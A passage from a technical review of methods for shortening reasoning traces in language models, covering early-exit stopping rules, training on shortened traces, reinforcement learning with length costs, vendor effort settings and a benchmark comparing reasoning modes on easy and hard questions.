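The method stops the model when a running estimate of EAT's variance falls below a threshold. In the paper's experiments, EAT levelled off at about the point where accuracy stopped improving. Entropy measured within the reasoning was much noisier and had no clear relationship with accuracy.

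In the pen trace, suppose the reply starts with the price and the forced-answer shares are its probabilities. EAT is 0.38 after step 2, 0 after step 3, 0.23 after step 4 and 0.62 after step 5. It returns to 0.38 after step 6, then stays at 0.23 from step 7 to step 10. Because EAT is steady only in the last few steps, this rule would stop later than a confidence rule, but the doubt in step 5 wouldn't make it stop at the wrong point. However, EAT can also be steady because the model remains uncertain, as when it makes no progress on a problem it can't solve.

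*Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a related rule that measures the entropy of the whole trial answer at each step and stops the model when the average over all steps so far is low enough. Uncertain early steps raise this average and delay the exit.

### Steps that repeat the same meaning

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* looks for the point where new steps stop adding anything. Its method, PUMA, uses a small embedding model f, which the researchers trained to separate steps that make progress from steps that restate or rederive earlier material. The redundancy of step t is its highest cosine similarity to any of the k steps before it:

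sₜ = max cos( f(rⱼ), f(rₜ) ), for j from t − k to t − 1

By default, k is 1, so PUMA compares each step only with the one before. When the score is above 0.35, PUMA requests a trial answer and measures its confidence, much as DEER does. The model stops if two trial answers in a row match, the first with confidence above 0.98 and the second no more than 0.03 lower. After 50 steps, a run of redundant steps also ends the trace if any earlier trial answer had a confidence above 0.8.

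*Stop When Reasoning Converges* compared PUMA with Answer Convergence, Dynasor and DEER on the same questions. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of tokens saved. The token counts include the trial answers, and a negative saving means the method used more tokens than the full trace.

| Method | Distilled DeepSeek, 7B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
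| Answer Convergence | 35.1% / 81.9% | 21.9% / 83.7% | 23.2% / 90.9% |
| Dynasor | 45.9% / 36.6% | 58.3% / −4.7% | 79.7% / 3.0% |
| DEER | 57.9% / 21.5% | 61.2% / −30.7% | 81.3% / 22.4% |
| PUMA | 60.2% / 35.6% | 64.7% / 20.1% | 82.5% / 28.2% |

PUMA saved an average of 26.2% of tokens across five models. Its accuracy gains are less convincing than they look, because the average counts all five benchmarks equally, whatever their size. For the distilled model, accuracy fell 0.4 points on MATH-500 and two points on OlympiadBench, but the average rose, mainly because of a ten-point gain on the 2024 AIME, which is three problems out of 30.

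The researchers also removed parts of PUMA to see what each contributed. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points without the redundancy score, when the distilled model gave a trial answer at every step, and by 6.5 points without the confidence test. Repetition of meaning is therefore useful mainly for choosing when to check, since it can't on its own distinguish a model that has finished from one that is stuck repeating itself.

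### What the checks cost

Each trial answer uses tokens, and the model discards most of these answers. DEER checks at every hesitation word, so a model that produces many of these words also generates many tokens of trial answers. On GPQA, DEER made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B generate about four times as many tokens as its full traces contain. The overhead is larger for programming, where a trial answer is a whole program. On LiveCodeBench, Dynasor tripled the distilled model's output, while DEER reduced it by 1.6% and PUMA by 19.0%.

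PUMA made the distilled 7-billion-parameter model 1.40 times as fast and a 14-billion-parameter version 1.28 times as fast. Its embedding model took at most about 1% of the running time, and the trial answers added at most 0.57 seconds per question. DEER was slower than full reasoning on both models, even though its traces were shorter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose computing trial answers in parallel with the main trace.

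ThinkBrake adds almost no computation because it uses probabilities that the model has already computed. EAT needs one extra prediction per check. ThoughtTerminator's text search also adds very little computation, and it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

### What a successful stop shows

A stopping rule that keeps accuracy the same is stronger evidence than a redundancy ratio in one respect, because it chooses where to stop without the answer key. PUMA's savings show that these models often don't need the last quarter of their tokens, and that a program can detect this while the model is writing.

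Stopping early changed some wrong answers to right ones and some right ones to wrong, and these changes can cancel out, leaving average accuracy the same. Savings can also come from questions the model would have gotten wrong anyway. When PUMA's fallback ended a trace, the answer was wrong both with and without the stop in 53–68% of cases. For the distilled model, the fallback accounted for about 13 of the 35.6 percentage points saved. Cutting text from a failed attempt doesn't show which steps produce right answers.

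A successful stop also doesn't show that the omitted text would have had no effect. As in the hiker example, a rule that stops the pen model after step 4 removes both the doubt in step 5 and the need for step 6. The rule can't show which of the first four steps the answer depended on.

### The best possible stopping rule

Guan and colleagues used OTBench to work out how much a perfect rule could save. They already had the accuracy at each cut, as described earlier, so they could calculate the best result available with an average budget of B tokens:

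F(B) = max average accuracy, subject to average tokens ≤ B

They did this for three kinds of control. The first allows either full reasoning or none on each question. The second sets a token cap for each question and applies it to all 16 traces. The third sets a separate stopping point for each trace.

| Control | Share of tokens needed to match full-trace accuracy | Highest accuracy | Share of tokens at highest accuracy |
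|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none | 71.4% | about 73% | 94.2% |
| A cap per question | 35.0% | about 76% | 87.2% |
| A stop per trace | 14.2% | about 81% | 58.6% |

The ranking is guaranteed mathematically, because a cap can be zero or unlimited and separate stops can reproduce any cap, so only the sizes of the gaps are empirical findings. A cap does much worse than separate stops because traces for the same question reach the answer at different points. If one trace for the pen question needs 300 tokens and another needs 700, a cap of 300 cuts off the second too soon and a cap of 700 wastes 400 tokens on the first.

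These figures are upper limits because the calculation uses the measured accuracy at every cut, which depends on the answer key and on text the model hadn't yet written when it would have had to stop. The calculation also allows stopping immediately on questions the model never gets right. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on each of four questions. It could answer two of them correctly after 200 tokens and one after 900, and it never gets the fourth right. With hindsight, it needs 1,300 of the 4,000 tokens to keep its three right answers. A rule that stops at the same points on those three but lets the fourth run to the end, because it can't detect that the question is hopeless, needs 2,300.

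The sampling noise described earlier also inflates these limits. The 81% ceiling is the accuracy at the end of the trace (72.3%) plus the nine-point average fall from the peak, and some of that fall is noise. The true ceiling is probably below 80%.

Guan and colleagues then tested one public method of each kind, with ThinkBrake representing early exit. All three fell below the best possible curve. The test may underestimate ThinkBrake, because OTBench lets it stop only at step boundaries about 256 tokens apart, while the original can stop after any sentence. On the other hand, OTBench doesn't count the computation needed to produce the signal.

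For a closer comparison, Song and colleagues inserted the end marker after each sentence of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's traces and picked the best stopping point in hindsight. The table shows averages over their four mathematics sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 85.9% | None |
| ThinkBrake | 80.4% | 27% |
| Best stop in hindsight | 94% | 54% |

ThinkBrake saved half as many tokens as the hindsight rule and lowered accuracy, while the hindsight rule raised it. Song and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the model's failures comes from overthinking rather than inability. The hindsight figures probably overstate that portion because, like Caldarella and colleagues' rate, they count a single correct reply at any cut as a success, and that reply can be lucky. Much of the gap between ThinkBrake and the hindsight rule may therefore be impossible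 to close without access to the correct answer.

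## Training models to write shorter traces

Early exit requires a check on every question the model answers. Developers can instead train the model to write less, which adds no computation after training. They can fine-tune it on shortened traces, or use reinforcement learning with a reward that falls as outputs get longer or with separate credit for each step.

### Fine-tuning on shortened traces

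Each training example has a question x, a shortened trace c and an answer y. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ ln p_θ(c, y | x)

where the sum runs over the examples. The model learns to reproduce the shortened trace token by token, so the result depends on how the researcher shortened it.

Chen and colleagues generated their training examples by having QwQ-32B-Preview answer each question ten times and discarding the wrong outputs. The shortest correct output averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. Fine-tuning the same model on the shortest ones reduced the length of its MATH-500 outputs only slightly, from 2,408 tokens to 2,360.

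Preference training worked better. It pairs a short output with a long one for the same question and makes the short one more likely relative to the long one. The researchers then removed solutions from the short outputs before training and got these results on MATH-500.

| Short examples used in training | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2,408 | 93.0% |
| Shortest right output, uncut | 1,872 | 92.4% |
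| Cut after the first correct solution | 1,016 | 91.0% |
| Cut after the second correct solution | 1,331 | 92.8% |
| Only solutions with a new strategy | 1,286 | 91.8% |

The first kind of cut would keep steps 1 to 3 of the pen trace, and the second would also keep step 4, which confirms £12 from the unit price. Chen and colleagues kept that second solution because they expected a model trained on single solutions to revert to behaving like an ordinary chat model. Keeping it added about 315 tokens per problem and recovered nine of the ten problems lost with the shorter examples, though part of such a small difference could be due to chance.

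The paper says that this method cut MATH-500 output by 48.6%, but the token counts in its table give 45%. The cut on ASDIV, the easiest set, is 48.6%, so the paper may have attached the figure to the wrong benchmark. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point on GPQA, where outputs were 35% shorter. On the 2024 AIME, it fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

Examples cut after the first correct solution contained 1.1 solutions on average, so at most about one in ten showed a wrong attempt followed by a right one. Training data like this contains many checks that confirm an answer and very few that correct one. This shortage may not matter much, since Kang and colleagues found that adding corrections to the training data barely changed accuracy.

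### Cutting steps and cutting tokens

TokenSkip, an early method from 2025, works on a finer scale. Yue and colleagues write that it estimates the importance of each token in a trace, keeps those above a threshold and fine-tunes the model on what remains. A sentence such as "so six groups at £2 each come to £12" might shrink to "six groups £2 £12".

In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared deleting whole steps from reasoning traces with deleting single words. They fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen chat models on the shortened traces. To choose what to delete, they used entropy, surprisal (how improbable the text was), or LLMLingua-2, a model trained to predict which tokens a summary should preserve.

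They report a 70–80% overlap between the steps that different rules kept, and conclude that every rule finds the same core reasoning. The overlap is the number of steps both rules kept divided by the number at least one kept. If two rules each kept a share k of the steps at random, the overlap would be about k / (2 − k).

| Steps deleted | Entropy and surprisal | Entropy and LLMLingua-2 | Random choice |
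|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Only entropy and surprisal, which are closely related measures, chose sets of steps that overlap more than expected by chance. Entropy and LLMLingua-2 chose almost unrelated sets. Lyu and colleagues also found that the models learned about equally well from each rule's selection, which suggests that many different sets of steps are about as useful for training. Nikankin and colleagues' deletion tests suggest the same, since the order of deletion made little difference.

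Deleting individual tokens was much riskier than deleting whole steps. Qwen2.5-7B got 75.3% of mathematics questions right after training on full traces and 74.8% after training on traces with 30% of their steps deleted by the entropy rule. When the same rule deleted 30% of the tokens, accuracy was 54.6%. With surprisal it was 15.8%, and with LLMLingua-2 it was 74.1%. At this level of deletion, LLMLingua-2 removed 15% of the numbers, operators and logical words and 54% of common words such as "the", whereas entropy removed about 30% of each. Exempting mathematical and logical tokens from deletion recovered most of the lost accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.1% after training on full traces, 33.3% when half the tokens were deleted by surprisal, and 60.8% when numbers, operators and logical words were exempt.

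Training on shorter traces didn't reliably shorten outputs. The Qwen model trained on traces with half their steps removed wrote 87% as many tokens on mathematics as the model trained on full traces. The one trained on traces cut by LLMLingua-2, which removes individual tokens, wrote 21% more than the full-trace model. In a separate test with long traces, Llama models trained on half-length versions wrote outputs 60–81% of the original length on mathematics problems.

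Lyu and colleagues also tested whether reflective steps are more dispensable than others. About 30% of the steps in their long traces contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". They made each deletion rule remove more or fewer of these steps while keeping the total number removed the same, and accuracy changed little. The reflective steps were therefore no more dispensable than the rest, at least as training material.

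### Reinforcement learning with a length cost

Reinforcement learning can put a price on length directly. The general objective is

J(θ) = E[ correct(o) − λ × length(o) ]

where o is an output and λ is the price of length, much as in Zhai and colleagues' model. Several methods from 2025 use some form of it, including L1, O1-Pruner and the training of Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, give the Kimi rule, which compares each output with others for the same question:

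length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A wrong output gets the length reward only when it is negative, so a model isn't rewarded for short wrong answers. If four right answers to the pen question take 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 tokens, their length rewards are 0.5, 0.21, −0.07 and −0.5.

These penalties can work well. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares published methods on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using six sets of mathematics problems. The original model averaged 54.5% accuracy with 7,754 tokens per response. ThinkPrune, a 2025 method, reached 56.7% with 3,320 tokens, and a length penalty by Arora and Zanette reached 62.2% with 4,046.

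The penalty's drawback is that it applies to the whole output. If a model needs 300 tokens to reach an answer of £12 and then writes 700 more, the penalty makes the first 300 less likely too. Two methods from 2026 try to direct the penalty at the unneeded text.

### Editing successful attempts

Wei and colleagues argue that overthinking starts with how training assigns credit. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, gives every token in an output the same score. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and format, successful outputs repeated their answer more often than unsuccessful ones for the same question. Training therefore made both the repetition and the reasoning that found the answer more likely.

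Their method, dynamic rollout editing, changes the outputs that the model learns from:

1. The model writes four outputs per question, and a program finds the first sentence in each trace after which it can extract the correct answer.
2. From that sentence onward, the program inserts a "Final Answer" cue after each one until the model closes its reasoning with the same answer.
3. The program deletes the rest of the original trace and has the model write a new reply. If the reply is correct, the edited output joins the group. Otherwise an unedited copy takes its place.
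4. An accepted edit scores 1, any other correct output 0 and a wrong output −1.

If all four outputs for the pen question are right and the program edits each one to end after step 3, the four originals score 0 and the four edited versions score 1, which normalise to −1 and +1. A score of −1 would make the whole original trace less likely, including steps 1 to 3, so Wei and colleagues exclude the shared opening from the penalty. They also change the limit on how much the model can learn from any one token, because the inserted answer tokens are improbable at first and would reach that limit too soon.

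During training, the program accepted edits for 87% of the sampled outputs. The table gives average reasoning tokens and accuracy over three years of AIME problems, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Original | GRPO only | GRPO with Kimi's length reward | Edited outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 / 71.8% | 16,739 / 71.5% | 17,051 / 70.5% | 12,545 / 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 / 63.6% | 13,365 / 63.2% | 13,030 / 62.6% | 10,572 / 63.9% |
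| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 / 80.8% | 13,238 / 78.7% | 13,710 / 79.1% | 10,979 / 79.8% |

Editing cut reasoning tokens by 22–28% and changed accuracy by a point or less. The other methods barely shortened the traces, and S-GRPO, which gives a larger reward for a correct answer after an earlier exit, made them 4–9% longer.

Wei and colleagues' baselines may be weaker than they could have been. They trained the baselines for 100 steps and reported results from the last step, but stopped training their own method as soon as its traces were short enough on a validation set. Li and colleagues trained their own method for 1,200 steps, and in their comparison Arora and Zanette's penalty cut output by 35–48%, so Wei and colleagues' length-reward baseline might have done better with more training.

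### Crediting steps by making the model unlearn them

Li and colleagues try to measure how much the model depends on each step. They take the prefix before a step and force an answer from it. They then make a copy of the model and train it for five small updates so that it becomes unlikely to write that step after that prefix, with an extra term that discourages other changes. The step's credit is the change in the model's confidence in the forced answer:

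credit = | ℓ(answer | prefix, original model) − ℓ(answer | prefix, altered copy) |

ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The method doesn't regenerate any text, so later reasoning can't make up for the missing step, and no later copies of the answer remain to be read.

The absolute value hides the direction of the change. In the pen trace, the forced answer after step 4 is usually £12. If unlearning step 5, which introduces £36, makes a copy of the model more confident in £12, step 5 gets high credit even though it does harm. The forced answer may also be wrong, especially early in a hard problem, and the score then measures influence on a wrong answer.

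Two checks support using the score to measure influence. Unlearning high-credit steps changed the model's answers much more than unlearning low-credit steps did. It did no more damage to accuracy on unrelated questions, so general harm to the model doesn't explain the difference.

Altering the model for every step takes too much computing to do during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues therefore scored 1,000 correct traces in advance, labelled the top 40% of steps as high-credit and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the label. Their training method, IGPO, then uses the reward

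r = correct × (1 − 0.15 × σ(z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the output is longer than the average correct output for that question, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. A right answer of average length earns 0.925, one that is two standard deviations too long earns 0.868, and a wrong answer earns 0. Each output's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other 15 outputs in its group.

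An overlong right answer therefore gets a negative score only when nearly all the other answers are right too, so training discourages long answers mainly on questions the model already solves. IGPO adjusts the scores of correct outputs step by step. If the score is negative, high-credit steps are exempt from it. If it is positive, low-credit steps receive only 50% or 70% of it, depending on the model.

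The next table gives averages over six mathematics sets for the distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The AttnPO method scores steps by the attention they receive.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.4% | 6,557 | 90.8% | 51.5% | 37.1% |
| Arora and Zanette's length penalty | 73.7% | 4,233 | 93.8% | 58.5% | 39.2% |
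| AttnPO | 73.1% | 2,922 | 92.8% | 57.2% | 38.1% |
| IGPO | 73.9% | 2,491 | 91.9% | 56.3% | 42.6% |

IGPO cut output by 62%. The plain length penalty alone produced most of the accuracy gain, and it did better than IGPO on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the 2024 AIME. Step credit mainly saved more tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, IGPO raised accuracy by 8.4 points and cut output by 57%, while the plain penalty alone raised accuracy by 7.7 points.

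A limit on output length probably inflates these gains, as may have happened with DEER. Li and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens, and the original 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 12,327 on the 2024 AIME, so many of its responses must have hit the cap before reaching an answer. Wei and colleagues allowed up to 81,920 tokens (40,960 for Qwen3-8B), and their accuracy gains were under half a point.

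A simpler score can work nearly as well as a more elaborate one. When Li and colleagues replaced unlearning with the perturbation test from Zhao and colleagues, accuracy was similar and responses were somewhat longer.

### Harder problems, unfamiliar tasks and checks

After training with dynamic rollout editing, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 2.1 points lower on the 2025 AIME and 2.5 points lower on the 2026 exam. With 480 answers per exam, differences of that size could be due to chance, but all the trained versions of this model were less accurate on average than the original.

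The savings can also shrink on subjects outside the training data. Wei and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and their method saved 28–32% of reasoning tokens on most AIME sets but 8–17% on programming. IGPO, also trained on mathematics, carried over better. It cut the 7-billion-parameter model's output by 39% on LiveCodeBench with no loss of accuracy, and by half on GPQA, where accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.9%.

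Training can also move reasoning from the trace into the reply. When Wei and colleagues skipped testing whether the model could end its reasoning at the chosen point, accuracy fell and replies got longer. The model was apparently using the reply to finish reasoning it should have completed in the trace.

There is little evidence on the quality of shorter traces. Li and colleagues used a separate model, ReasonEval-7B, to score traces from IGPO and AttnPO. IGPO's steps were less redundant than AttnPO's on all six mathematics sets and more often valid on most of them. The comparison leaves out the original model, so it can't show whether shortening made the reasoning more or less sound. Neither paper measures how often the trained model catches its own mistakes.

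In one of their examples, the shorter trace tells the reader less about how the model interpreted the problem. The problem asks for the volume of the cube "that has the shortest possible side lengths" from which someone could cut a steel sphere with a 3-inch radius. The AttnPO model wrote 401 tokens, including a passage that raised and rejected the possibility that the phrase implied a different arrangement. The IGPO model wrote 162 tokens and gave the same correct answer, 216, without discussing the phrase. A reader of the shorter trace can't tell whether the model considered that condition.

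### What a shorter model reveals about the original

Training changes the model, so a correct answer from a shorter trace doesn't prove that the omitted steps were unnecessary for the original model. The pen model might learn to write "18 pens cost £12" straight away, even if the original needed to write out the division of 18 by 3. In the equations for step 3 given earlier, the model could do the calculation while replying, as a backup. Training can create or strengthen that backup, making step 3 removable in the new model whatever its role in the original.

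Wei and colleagues stopped training when the new model's complete traces were shorter, on average, than the original model's traces up to their first correct answer. Because the new model reaches its answer within its own trace, it was answering sooner on average than the original on the validation set. Wei and colleagues report that most of the reduction came after the first correct answer, but some must have come before it.

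A direct test would give the new model's short traces to the original model and force it to answer from each one. If the original model answered correctly, and usually failed with no trace, the short trace would be sufficient for it too, but this wouldn't show that the new model relied on the trace. If the original model failed with the short trace, the new model would probably be doing more of the reasoning in its activations, and the trace would be a poorer record of how it reached the answer.

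When Wei and colleagues stopped protecting the shared opening, the text before the first correct answer shrank the most, and accuracy later fell. This suggests the model was using at least some of that text, although penalizing correct reasoning could also have damaged the model in other ways.

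## Thinking budgets and effort settings in deployed models

Most people who want a shorter trace can't retrain a model or attach a probe to it, so they rely on the settings the developer provides. Some settings cut the model off, some signal it to write less, and others determine whether it writes a trace at all.

### How the controls work

The simplest control is a cap on total output. Google's developer page *Gemini thinking* describes its cap as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how much the model tries to reason. With a cap of 600 tokens, the pen model would stop after step 6 without replying, and the user would still pay for 600 tokens. OpenAI warns that this can happen and advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the reply.

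Inserting an end marker when the model reaches its limit guarantees a reply, as in the budget forcing that Muennighoff and colleagues used. With a limit of 500 tokens, the pen model would stop after step 5 and usually reply £36.

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the system adds the chosen effort level to the text the model reads. Anthropic presumably trained its models to respond to it. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the level as a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget. At low effort, the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level.

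Anthropic's older thinking budgets worked similarly, despite the name. *Extended thinking* explains that the number goes into the prompt as a target and that the model may stop well before it. Gemini 2.5 models could also overshoot or undershoot their budgets, according to *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese version of Google's guide from 2025.

A hybrid reasoning model can answer with or without a trace. One way to switch the trace off is to leave it empty, much as in NoThinking, but the reasoning may again move into the reply. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash can still produce reasoning-style text with a thinking budget of zero. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists other side effects of turning reasoning off, including that Claude Opus 5 sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the tool presumably never runs.

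A router is a separate program that reads the question and picks a model or a mode. OpenAI used one in ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. If a router classified the pen question as easy and sent it to a mode with no trace, the model would answer correctly only 6 times in 16.

Many current models decide for themselves whether to reason before answering. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking, and Google calls its version dynamic thinking. According to Anthropic, Claude may skip reasoning on simple requests, such as factual questions, at low and medium effort, but it always reasons at the two highest levels. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message discourages a trace. The model has to decide before writing any reasoning, so it can mistake a hard question for an easy one.

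### From token budgets to named levels

In 2025, developers gave users different controls over reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 let users set a thinking budget in tokens, with a maximum of 24,576 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Setting the Gemini budget to zero switched reasoning off in Flash, while −1 let the model choose. Alibaba's Qwen3 models had one mode with a reasoning trace and one without.

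OpenAI used named effort levels. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* reference page shows that models before GPT-5.1 used medium effort by default and lacked a "none" level. GPT-5.1 added "none" and made it the default.

Google moved to named levels in November 2025, when *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced a setting that limits the maximum depth of the model's reasoning. Anthropic began phasing out token budgets with its Claude 4.6 models, and requests that set one now fail on almost every model from Claude 4.7 onward. Anthropic warns that this changes behavior as well as syntax. Claude reasoned on every request when given a fixed budget, but with adaptive thinking it can skip reasoning on easy requests.

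| Developer | Control in 2025 | Control in late 2026 | Can users switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Token budget | Effort, from low to max | Not on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, but possible on Haiku 5.5 up to high effort |
| OpenAI | Effort level, plus a router in ChatGPT | Effort, up to max | Not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, but possible on GPT-6 Luna |
| Google | Token budget | Thinking level, from low to high on Gemini 3.8 Flash | No "off" level for Gemini 3 models |
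| DeepSeek | Separate reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 | On/off switch plus low, high and max effort | Yes |

Several newer models lack the lowest settings their predecessors offered. GPT-6 Sol accepts the "none" setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol reject it. Claude Opus 5 lets users switch reasoning off at high effort or below, but Opus 5.5 doesn't. Gemini 3.6 Flash has a "minimal" level that Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash lack.

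Some default levels have also come down. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort, and Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. Google made the same change between the Gemini 3 Flash preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These changes fit the truncation results, in which models lost much more accuracy with no trace than with a shorter one. But developers may have had other reasons, such as the cost of supporting two modes.

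Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects requests to switch reasoning off, but Anthropic offers an intermediate mode in which the model doesn't reason before it starts and writes only short progress updates between tool calls.

### What an effort level means

The same effort level can produce different amounts of reasoning in different models. Anthropic, for example, calibrated Sonnet 5.5's levels differently from Sonnet 5's. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises people moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to test their current level and the one below, because GPT-5.6 can often match the older model's quality with fewer tokens.

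Different effort names can also select the same setting. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran requests for low effort at high, though DeepSeek planned to change this in August 2026. DeepSeek's *思考模式*, apparently a later version in Chinese, maps seven names onto three levels. "Minimal" and "low" run at low; "medium", "high" and "xhigh" run at high; and "max" and "ultra" run at max. A tester who plotted accuracy at medium, high and xhigh would be measuring the same setting three times, and any difference between the points would be noise.

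Defaults also depend on where the model runs. On DeepSeek's own service, the model reasons unless the user switches reasoning off. In an example from vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with the open-source program vLLM, a request with no reasoning setting produces no trace.

Anthropic states that the effort setting affects all of the model's output, including tool use, and that lower effort means fewer and shorter tool calls. At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check when it follows long instructions for multi-step work. If accuracy falls at low effort on such work, the cause could be the skipped searches rather than the shorter reasoning.

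Developers acknowledge that more effort brings diminishing returns. Anthropic writes that high effort provides most of the gain in capability for Claude Fable 5.2, a model for demanding reasoning. Max effort costs more than xhigh and often adds little. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 5 can overthink simpler tasks at max effort. OpenAI recommends xhigh only where a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. These are the companies' judgments of their own products, and they don't include accuracy figures for each level, so they can't show how large the gains or losses are.

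### Comparing the two modes on easy and hard questions

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of reasoning. Half of the benchmark is easy questions, where a reasoning trace should be unnecessary, and half is hard questions, where it should help. They tested 33 models, including several hybrid models with and without thinking.

The easy half has 133 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH and 1,327 general questions across 72 subjects, such as how many centimeters are in a one-meter rod. Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with no reasoning phase, wrote the general questions and their answers. It then answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept only the questions for which all eight answers matched the original.

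This procedure makes the questions easy for a model that doesn't write a trace. It could also preserve a mistake, since Llama-4-Maverick might repeat the same wrong answer eight times. A better model that answered correctly would then be marked wrong.

Aggarwal and colleagues built the hard half from 100 types of puzzle and four mathematics sets. They kept only those on which Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning beat the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B without it by more than ten percentage points. This left 11 types of puzzle, with 50 questions each, and 60 competition mathematics problems. The hard half was therefore selected for tasks where reasoning helps, at least for Qwen3. In the final results, the gap between those two models was only 10.3 points. It would probably be larger if every task truly had a gap above ten points, so some tasks may have passed the filter partly by luck.

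The score for the easy half combines accuracy and length. For each limit t from 0 to 1,000 tokens, the researchers calculate the share of questions that the model answers correctly with fewer than t reasoning tokens, then average over all the limits. This amounts to

A = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × max(0, 1 − Tᵢ/1,000)

where n is the number of questions, cᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 otherwise, and Tᵢ is the number of reasoning tokens. A right answer with no trace scores 1, one with 300 tokens scores 0.7 and one with 1,000 or more scores 0. Using the forced-answer shares given earlier, the pen model would average 0.375 with no trace, 0.7 if it stopped after step 3 and 0 with its full trace.

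The score for the hard half, B, is plain accuracy. The overall score is

F = 2AB / (A + B)

which stays close to the lower of the two. The table shows the hybrid models in both modes, with every score out of 100. The token counts for easy questions cover the trace alone, while those for hard questions seem to include the reply.

| Model and mode | Easy: accuracy | Easy: tokens | Easy: score A | Hard: accuracy B | Hard: tokens | Overall F |
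|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no trace | 89.0 | 0 | 88.8 | 6.9 | 1,943 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trace | 93.8 | 1,519 | 20.6 | 29.2 | 13,072 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, no trace | 95.9 | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0 | 2,223 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trace | 98.1 | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7 | 13,858 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, no trace | 96.9 | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 1,501 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, trace | 98.3 | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 12,057 | 23.2 |
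| Claude Sonnet 4, no trace | 97.4 | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 2,229 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, trace | 99.3 | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 14,035 | 64.2 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 71.1, and GPT-OSS-120B had the highest among open models, 68.3. They did well because they adjusted the length of their reasoning more to suit the difficulty of the question. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 154 reasoning tokens on easy questions and 4,968 on hard ones.

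Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often write hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without improving performance. Their table doesn't support this for the hybrid models, which all became more accurate with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4's error rate, for example, fell from 2.6% to 0.7%. The earlier example of checks showed the same pattern.

A fairer comparison is the number of extra tokens used per additional correct answer. For Claude Sonnet 4, this is about 37,000 on easy questions (706 ÷ 0.019) and 45,000 on hard questions, so its reasoning was no more wasteful on the easy ones. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, it is about 117,000 on easy questions and 29,000 on hard ones. The estimates for easy questions are rough because they depend on accuracy gains of only one or two percentage points.

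The overall ranking also depends heavily on the 1,000-token limit. At that limit, Qwen3-235B-A22B scores lower with a trace than without one, although the trace nearly triples its accuracy on hard questions. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, its easy score with a trace would be about 82 and its overall score about 66, twice its score without a trace. The right limit depends on how much the user cares about cost and delay, so it can't be determined from a benchmark.

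Based on the scores in the table, a perfect router that sent every easy question to the mode without a trace and every hard question to the mode with one would score 70.5 overall with Qwen3-235B-A22B and 72.9 with Claude Sonnet 4. Both are close to o3's score and require no change to the model. A real router would have to recognise hard questions, which may be easier than usual on this benchmark because the two halves look so different. Aggarwal and colleagues tried routers, prompts and training rewards, and found that improving scores on one half often lowered scores on the other.

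### What an accuracy curve can show

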